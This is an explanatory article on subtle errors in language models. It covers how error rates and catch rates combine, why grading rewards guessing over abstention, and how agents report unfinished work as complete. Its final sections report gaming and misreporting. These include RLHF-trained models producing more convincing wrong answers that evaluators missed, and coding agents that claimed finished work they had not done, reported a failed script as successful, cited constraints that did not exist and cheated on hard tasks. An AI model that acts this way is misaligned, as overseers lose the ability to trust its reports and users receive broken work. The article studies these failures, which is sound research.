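# Subtle failures in partly reliable language models: how often they occur and how often they are caught

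## What counts as a subtle failure, and how error rates and catch rates combine

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look up facts, write software, draft medical notes and prepare legal documents, and the models are usually right on much of this work. Their errors can be hard to spot because wrong answers are written as fluently as right ones.

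In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three separate attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. The paper also includes an invented greeting, "Greatings. How kan eye help?", whose errors are obvious to anyone who reads English. But a person who asked for the birthday only once would have no reason to doubt "3 July". Models now rarely misspell a greeting, but they still produce plausible falsehoods like the birthday, which the field calls hallucinations.

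### Failure against a standard

Whether an output counts as a failure depends on the standard applied, and the choice of standard can matter more than the system. A buyer can therefore learn very little from an error rate quoted without its standard. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial "AI scribes", products that turn a medical consultation into a note for the clinician to sign. They collected 565 notes and had other AI models try to refute each suspected error. Between 28% and 97% of the same sampled notes contained a confirmed failure, depending on how strict a standard the reviewing models applied. Changing only the review instruction, from strict to lenient, raised the share of suspected errors that survived review from 9.3% to 79.0%.

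A subtle failure is an output that is wrong, incomplete or not what was asked for, but gives no obvious sign of it. For example, two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. Medical notes often contain an examination, so a tired clinician could easily sign one of these without noticing the error.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) defines a related term, "invisible failure", as a case where something went wrong and the user gave no overt indication of a problem. This definition depends on the user's reaction, whereas "subtle" describes the output. A failure can be invisible without being subtle, since a user may leave without comment after a plainly useless answer.

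A partly reliable system is right often enough for people to rely on it and wrong often enough for its errors to matter. The error rates that fit this description depend on the use. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) remark in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a system which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working alone. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, call a model "reliable" only if it always or nearly always answers clear questions correctly.

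The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong by the stated standard. The catch rate, q, is the share of those wrong outputs that a checker, either a person or another program, identifies. A reviewer who finds four wrong outputs among 100 has a catch rate of 100% if there were four in total, and 40% if there were ten.

### How training and requests produce errors

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they repeatedly adjust the model to better predict the text in an enormous collection. It learns which sentences are likely, but a likely sentence may be false. In post-training, they turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on tasks where a grader scores its attempts and high-scoring behaviour is made more common.

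Human feedback often supplies part of that grading. People pick the better of two answers, and the developers train a second model to predict those choices. Further training favours answers that the second model scores highly.

Some errors occur because the training data leave many facts unsettled. A model can learn spelling from patterns in millions of examples, but no pattern connects a person's name with a birthday. If the date appeared rarely or never in the data, the model has little basis for getting it right.

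Grading can also reward the wrong thing. Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which Kalai and colleagues argue favours guessing. Human raters prefer answers that agree with them, according to research summarised in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). Automatic graders have bugs, and in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic's models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith concede that a training environment may be "bugged, broken, or otherwise susceptible to unintended strategies". A model that finds such a strategy gets the reward without doing the intended work.

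The last source is an incomplete request. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, describe a travel adviser whose instructions cover its task and tone but never mention visas or the weather. It can write a pleasant seven-day itinerary for China in which every sentence is true, but the traveller may still get stuck at the border without a visa.

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements they haven't been given, using 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and three models from 2024 and early 2025. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only in certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather, they did so in 22.9% of cases. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy on it by 22.6% on average. Stating every requirement didn't solve the problem, because accuracy on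 the stated requirements dropped by as much as 19% as the list grew.

### The undetected error rate

A wrong output gets through when the system errs, which happens with probability p, and the checker then misses the error, which happens with probability 1 − q. The undetected error rate, as a share of all outputs, is therefore

p(1 − q).

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, use this expression in a model of paid workers who review AI output. Their workers correct whatever they catch, so p(1 − q) is also the error rate of the finished work. If the checker throws caught errors away instead, the finished pile shrinks by pq, and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

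p(1 − q) / (1 − pq).

This assumes that the checker never rejects a correct output.

In an invented example of what the formulas imply, System A is wrong 30% of the time, and its users, who have learned to distrust it, catch 95% of its errors. System B is wrong 5% of the time, and its users catch 40% of its errors. The last column shows System B with more careful users.

| Per 1,000 outputs (invented figures) | System A | System B | System B, checked better |
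|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, p | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Catch rate, q | 95% | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong outputs | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| Caught and discarded | 285 | 20 | 35 |
| Wrong and accepted | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Undetected errors, share of all outputs | 1.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Undetected errors, share of accepted outputs | 2.1% | 3.1% | 1.6% |

System B makes errors one-sixth as often as System A, but its users miss twice as many errors as A's users do. They would have to catch 70% of B's errors to match A's uncaught error rate of 1.5%.

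A is not necessarily the better choice, because its users discard 285 of every thousand outputs, compared with 20 for B, and someone has to redo them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) suggests settling such trade-offs by finding how bad an undetected error would have to be to change the decision. For every thousand outputs, choosing B avoids redoing 265 but lets through 15 more errors. Ignoring the time spent on checking, B is better as long as an undetected error is less than about 18 times as bad as having to redo an output. That is surely true for a restaurant suggestion, but it may well not be for a drug dose.

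### Does the catch rate fall as systems improve?

The example assumes that B's users catch a smaller share of errors. Whether q actually falls as p falls is an empirical question, but there are reasons to expect it. The most obvious is that people who rarely find a mistake may stop checking carefully.

Even a perfectly sensible checker could catch a smaller share of errors when a system makes fewer of them. In Lijo's model, a checker knows the true error rate and keeps looking only while the expected benefit exceeds the time spent. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to clean up if it escapes. The checker then stops when 0.85% of outputs are wrong and undetected, for any system with an error rate above 0.85%. The catch rate is therefore about 97% when the error rate is 30%, and 83% when it is 5%. The better system saves checking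 time, but the finished work is no cleaner. A checker who wrongly believes that the 30% system errs 3% of the time lets through ten times as many errors as one who knows the true rate.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, using a Claude model that checked short financial briefs against company filings. Its instructions stated the cost of each check and of each missed error. When the reviewer was correctly told that 2% of drafts were wrong, it checked nothing in three out of four reviews. When the rate was 10% or higher, it checked every line. Lijo then told it that the rate was 3% when it was actually 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. This is weak evidence about people, because the test used one model that was following the arithmetic in its instructions.

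Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed older experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew the proportions in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. Taking a majority vote of seven students increased the miss rate at 10%, because the typical student was wrong more often than right on those cells. However, these students were not reading persuasive text, and no AI had offered them an answer first.

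### False alarms

As the cancerous cells became rarer, the students' false-alarm rate, the share of healthy cells they wrongly flagged, also fell. Catch rates and false-alarm rates tend to move together, because a checker can catch more errors just by being more suspicious. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) gives a numerical illustration in which a checker's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20% and detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no gain in skill. A catch rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

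In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. They revised their own ratings only slightly more often when there was a planted error (21% of cases) than when there wasn't (17%). The formulas above assume that a caught error is removed, but in this study it often was not.

False alarms are a bigger problem for the better system. If users of System B wrongly flag 10% of its correct outputs, they raise 95 false alarms and catch 20 real errors per thousand outputs. More than four in five flags are mistaken, which is likely to teach people to ignore them.

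Checking can even do net harm if a needless "correction" spoils good work. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a company's study of its own product, gives the condition. In the notation used here, checking helps only if

p × q × r > (1 − p) × f × b,

where r is the share of caught errors that the checker repairs, f is the false-alarm rate, and b is the share of false alarms that end in damage. With r at 75% and f at 10%, checking makes System B worse once about one needless correction in six does damage. For System A, with the same r and f, it helps whatever the value of b.

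### Confidence scores and small samples

If a system's confidence showed where its errors were, nobody would need to check every answer. Researchers judge a confidence score by its calibration and its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. If a system is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

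A confidence score can be well calibrated and still be useless for separating successes from failures. If System B attached "95% sure" to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and its users couldn't tell from the score which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that calibration had improved noticeably. The ability to separate successes from failures had generally improved on simulated customer service but not on a set of general assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

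These rates all come from samples, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Fox and colleagues found failures in 31.3% of their 565 notes, with an interval from 27.0% to 35.6%. A physician reviewed 21 of the confirmed errors and upheld 20, or 95.2%, with a wider interval from 77.3% to 99.2%.

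This affects catch rates most, because they are calculated only from the wrong outputs. A thousand outputs from System B contain about 50 errors, and catching 20 of them gives an interval of roughly 28% to 54%. Researchers therefore often plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs to get enough cases. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a planted mistake may be easier to spot than one the system would have made itself.

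## OpenAI's 2025 analysis of why models guess when unsure

Models often guess when they are unsure. If they said "I don't know" instead, users would have far fewer errors to catch. In September 2025 Kalai and three colleagues, all at OpenAI except one at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued that pretraining pushes a model towards some false statements even when everything in its training text is true. The tests that developers use to compare models then reward guessing, they said, so developers have little incentive to remove the habit in later training. They published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in 2026, with an experiment on newer models.

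### From generating text to classifying it

In the first part, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that closely imitates its training text will produce invalid statements if it cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones well. It cannot do this well for strangers' birthdays, for example.

The proof divides a finite set of plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, both nonempty. "I don't know" counts as valid. P(x) is the probability of text x in the training data, and M(x) is the probability that the model produces it. (The paper uses p and p̂, but p already stands for the error rate above.) The training data contain no errors, so P(E) = 0. The model's error rate, err, is M(E), the total probability it gives to texts in E.

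The next step turns the model into a classifier. Half of the examples in its test come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The classifier labels a text valid if M(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and invalid otherwise. If m is the share of this test that it gets wrong, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between M(H) and P(H), where H is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, in which the model produces texts from H about as often as they occur in the training data.

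The factor of two comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. First, it may accept an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model assigns each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Second, it may reject a valid text. Rejected valid texts make up half as much of the test as they do of the training data. If δ is small, the model must assign the rejected texts, valid and invalid together, nearly as much probability as they have in the training data. Each rejected valid text gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of that probability goes to errors.

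For example, a model with no information about one person's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. Leaving "I don't know" aside, there is one valid text and 364 errors. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. H is empty, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

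With spelling, the classifier makes few mistakes, and the bound is near zero. Counting letters is an intermediate case. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. The pattern is simple, but language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and found the single D. A better model can therefore remove this kind of error, but reasoning cannot supply a birthday that is missing from the training data.

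### Facts that appear only once

Most training data contain some people's birthdays many times and others only once. Kalai and colleagues treat birthdays as "arbitrary facts", questions whose right answers are random and independent, so learning one does not help with another. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

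In a training set of ten birthday statements, four might be about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, and one each about three private people. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the singleton rate is 3/10. This rate is also a good estimate of the chance that the next such statement will be about somebody new, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model states birthdays for people it has no data on about as often as real text does, and it has to guess them, so its error rate should be at least around 30%.

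The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

K is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, 364 for birthdays, and ln is the natural logarithm. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model (one that has had only pretraining) should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This leaves out the correction terms, which can be large. If δ is zero, a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18.0% with 100 million examples, but only 7.7% with one million. With ten thousand examples, or with the ten in the illustration above, the correction is so large that the bound falls below zero and sets no minimum error rate.

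This error rate also weights each person by how often they appear in text. The rate could be much higher on a test that included obscure people as often as famous ones.

A low singleton rate does not guarantee a low hallucination rate, because the result sets only a minimum. Country capitals appear repeatedly in training data, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic publications also appear repeatedly, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists, but models are notorious for inventing them. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store such details less reliably than a database does. They also report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the predicted relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

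### Why later training keeps the guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong grading discourages this by giving "I don't know" zero points. A guess with probability c of being right earns c points on average, so even a random birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Training on human approval can distort answers in other ways, but this argument depends only on how tests are scored.

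The researchers examined ten benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model gives replies to real users a score out of ten. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations, so bluffing may still score higher than admitting uncertainty. They argue that adding another test for hallucinations would do little as long as developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by accuracy.

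The argument about incentives is less secure than the theorem, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under competing scoring rules to see how much the rule matters. In *Nature* they tested a narrower point, whether accuracy scores discourage a known remedy. They had four models answer each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for xAI's Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy. Under a rule that deducted one point for each wrong answer, the remedy raised all four scores, from 0.43 to 0.52 points per question for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.02 to 0.21 for Grok 4.

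### Charging for wrong answers

The proposed solution is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with a probability c of being right can then expect

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if c is greater than t.

For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. At 75% it breaks even, and at 60% it loses 0.6 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the *Nature* version.) The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

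Negative marking is an old idea, and several national exams have used it. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for a wrong answer stated in each question's instructions, and they want this done in the main benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, rather than in specialist tests of hallucination. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher can depend on the penalty the testers picked. Stating it allows one model to do best whatever the penalty, by guessing freely when there is none and holding back when it is high.

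### Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's announcement of the paper compared two of its small models on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues took the figures from GPT-5's documentation, so they are 2025 results. The last three rows below are calculated from the first three.

| SimpleQA, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
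| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Points per 100 questions, charge of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, charge of 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but it makes almost three times as many errors. The newer model avoids most of those errors by abstaining, so its users don't have to catch them. But more than half of the answers it does give are wrong, and a model that always abstained would score higher than both under either penalty for wrong answers.

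The *Nature* version has a similar comparison that separates knowledge from willingness to guess. With no instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, very close to o4-mini's 20.2% and 79.3%. The two models were about equally good at answering these questions, and nearly all of the difference in errors came from abstention. Abstaining lowered GPT-5-mini's share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. For most purposes that is an excellent trade, but an accuracy score reflects only the drop in right answers.

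Not all of OpenAI's models abstained as often. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, lists SimpleQA results for two versions of GPT-5. One had an accuracy of 46% and a hallucination rate of 49%, and the other 44% and 52%. If these are shares of all questions, the two versions abstained about 5% and 4% of the time.

### Calibration, abstention and the bound

The theorem gives a useful bound only when δ is small. It should be small after pretraining, because if a model gave the texts in H too much or too little total probability, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training that works well should already have made that adjustment. Post-training may not keep δ small. In OpenAI's charts, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated afterwards. The bound therefore applies to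 base models and doesn't set a minimum error rate for post-trained models such as ChatGPT or Claude.

A model can avoid errors by abstaining. Suppose the training text always gives a date for the person in the earlier example, but the model always says "I don't know". H then contains only "I don't know", which has a probability of one under the model and zero in the training text, so δ is one and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and describe hallucinations as inevitable only for base models.

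In this theorem, "calibration" refers to how often a model produces certain texts, not to the confidence scores it gives. A model that abstained at the right times could have a large δ and still give perfectly calibrated confidence scores.

How much a model can answer without hallucinating is a more useful question than whether hallucination is "inevitable". Kalai and colleagues point out that a database of stored answers with a calculator attached would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" for everything else. Such a system would be of little use as an assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) makes the same point using computability theory, the study of what programs can compute. A system can trivially avoid hallucination by abstaining on every input, so the substantive problem is how large a class of inputs it can be guaranteed to answer correctly.

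The framework also defines errors crudely. It counts a biography with one wrong date the same as a wholly invented one, and it has no category for hedged answers such as "I'd guess September". It also doesn't cover a question about "phones" that the user meant to be about landlines, because the text alone doesn't show that an answer about mobiles is wrong. Web search reduces hallucinations, but a guess still scores better than an abstention when the search finds nothing useful.

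### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In the *Nature* experiment, announcing a penalty of 1 for wrong answers raised the scores of all four models without the two-answer remedy. Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro only from 0.43 to 0.46. Kalai and colleagues found that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. They still abstained far too little. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

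Smaller models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). At a threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than a model that always abstains would. Adding one line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, the threshold had almost no effect, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

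Poor self-knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, because models also did badly when Moon's prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct and they only had to compare it with the threshold. Their average score was 0.037, on a scale where zero means ignoring the threshold and one means switching sharply at the right point. A gradual response centred on the right point could score as low as 0.22, but the models' average was well below that too.

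A developer could instead apply the threshold outside the model, by having the model estimate the probability that its answer is right and showing the answer only if the estimate is high enough. Moon tried this after correcting the estimates against questions with known answers, and it clearly beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5. But at 0.75, it did worse than that line when Moon applied a correction from one set of trivia questions to another. The method needs estimates that help predict whether an answer is right, and some models' stated confidence is unrelated to correctness.

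*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports better results for a larger model, Google's Gemma 27B, whose abstentions followed both its own confidence and the threshold in its instructions. But it gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. With no stated threshold, it tended to answer unless its confidence was below 38.6%, a much lower threshold than most people would set for a fact they meant to rely on.

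These results support OpenAI's explanation more strongly than its proposed remedy. Stating a penalty for wrong answers exposes overconfidence very effectively and makes some frontier models more careful, but getting a model to weigh the penalty properly seems to need separate training. Moon tried training one 7-billion-parameter model on stated thresholds, but it did not behave consistently at thresholds it had not seen.

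### Abstention in 2026 models and benchmarks

Some 2026 evaluations do penalise guessing. Anthropic reports a "net score", the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. Each wrong answer subtracts one point, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right. The AA-Omniscience Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, rewards correct recall and also penalises invented answers. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the index and on its accuracy component, but only 15th on the component that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. A model can evidently get the top combined score by knowing more, even if it often guesses when it doesn't know.

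Results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, fit this pattern. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's documentation for that model, reports its results on 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult factual questions that models answer without web search. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and 27.0% wrong, and was unsure on 12.9%, for a net score of 33.1 (correct minus wrong). Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, got 41% right. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Mythos Preview would have scored about −21 per hundred questions, although it had not been told to expect a penalty.

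Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. It would still look like an improvement if only accuracy were reported.

Models also differ widely in how often they abstain on the same task. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on made-up species of microbe and explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. The models invented a classification in 33.6% of replies overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano had the lowest rate, compared with 2.5% for the full GPT-5. This fits a remark in OpenAI's announcement that a small model may find it easier to know its limits, but the worst performer,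 a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, was also small. The test could not show whether a model abstains too often, because every species was fictitious and a model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score.

The Next Web (2026) reported in September that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. This most recent figure is much lower than any of OpenAI's SimpleQA results, but it isn't comparable with the 49% of a year earlier because a hallucination rate depends heavily on the questions. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that Astra's documentation does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. A hallucination rate on its own also can't distinguish a model that knows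 more from one that abstains more. GPT-5-mini's error rate on SimpleQA was 77% or 21%, depending only on whether its instructions told it to guess.

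## Agents that present incomplete work as finished

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which work through a job in many steps by running programs, editing files or browsing the web, and then report what they did. An agent can skip a difficult step and still report that the job is finished. Right-or-wrong grading already favours guessing on short questions, and on longer work the grader also often can't see everything that went wrong.

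### Grading by appearance and grading by result

Some graders check the result directly. If an agent's task is to log in to a website, for example, a program can check whether the site shows the account as logged in, regardless of what the agent reports. Other graders, such as a person with three minutes to read a long answer or a second model that reads only the agent's summary, will reward whatever seems complete and correct.

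Training doesn't penalize a defect that the grader can't detect. In an invented example, a job has one hard part. The grader gives 1 point for work that appears complete, 0.2 points for work with an admitted gap, and 0 points if it finds a gap that the agent didn't mention. An agent that attempts the hard part succeeds half the time and otherwise admits the gap, so it averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 points. An agent that skips the hard part and reports a finished job averages 1 − q points, where q is the fraction of these hidden gaps that the grader catches. Skipping therefore scores higher if the grader catches fewer than 40% of them. If q is zero, hiding the gap scores the same as fixing it and takes less work.

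An agent can do all this without intending to deceive. Giving more credit for honesty would help. If an admitted gap earned 0.6 points, the break-even catch rate would fall to 20%. Grading by result would help more, but nobody has a program that can assess whether a research plan is good, and even automatic software tests can miss part of the job.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. The study compared small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, called a reward model, predicts people's judgments. It used two tasks with known right answers.

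In the first task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version of the reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. The second task was programming, which had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because the evaluators in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

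Afterwards, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The readers could consult the passage, the students could run the programs, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Nobody told them which version of the model had produced each output.

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators approved their outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often. The table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The catch rates are 100% minus the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted.

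| Task and source of the training score | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | Catch rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

If half of all answers are wrong, as expected from random choice between two options, the fall in the second row raises undetected errors from about 23% to 35% of all answers.

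The students tried at least as hard to check the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs usually failed the first. On the reading task, the original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing.

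Wen and colleagues also trained control models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The choice of score therefore mattered, not just the further training.

These catch rates come from evaluators who were short of time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words), which most adults would need about a quarter of an hour to read. The evaluators could therefore only search for relevant parts.

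### Problems with the training set-up

Later work cast doubt on how the models came to be misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task were never given the passage. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself, so they could not check whether it was true. The model being trained was given only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, this excerpt lacked the information needed to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. When the critics reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

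They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It no longer fell as the reward rose, though, as it had in their rerun of the original experiment. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the other changes may account for part of the difference.

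The original paper's first author told its critics, Chandna and colleagues, that the reward model didn't have the passage because human judges in an earlier study hadn't had it either. They answered that those judges had other aids and that the paper didn't mention the restriction. They think the reported effects are probably much too large, but they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

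This criticism is convincing, but part of the original finding still holds. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so the measured fall in catch rates still describes how people judged those particular models. They also didn't retrain the programming models, although they found that roughly a third of the programming problems were too long to fit fully in the model's input. However, the experiment can no longer show that ordinary RLHF, with a competent set-up, has this effect.

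The correction also fits the argument about graders. A reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme case of grading by appearance, and a model trained with the full text learned to answer correctly. In commercial training, graders usually see part of what they need, and neither experiment measures how much misleading output this partial view produces.

### Greenblatt's account of coding agents

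In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt described similar behaviour in much more capable agents, in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. He had mostly used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and found that they oversold their work, left problems out of their reports, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to let users interrupt it at various points. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The agent hadn't added the interruptions or done any testing. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When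 Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the program, it replied that it had not.

Another agent ran a script to set up some new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt found out only when he tried to use the machines.

Greenblatt saw these problems most on large and difficult tasks, on work outside ordinary software engineering, and on work that a program can't easily check. Within a task, agents tended to skip the trickier parts, especially when the omission wasn't immediately obvious. Outright cheating was most common on very hard tasks with no clear automatic score. On some sets of such tasks, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

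Telling an agent to be thorough didn't reliably help. Greenblatt made agents work through a checklist and let them stop only after stating that they had completed everything, but this statement was sometimes false. Agents also cited "time constraints" that didn't exist. A separate AI reviewer caught many problems, but the first agent's write-up sometimes misled it. Together, the instructions and reviewers he tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect of it and about 50% of another.

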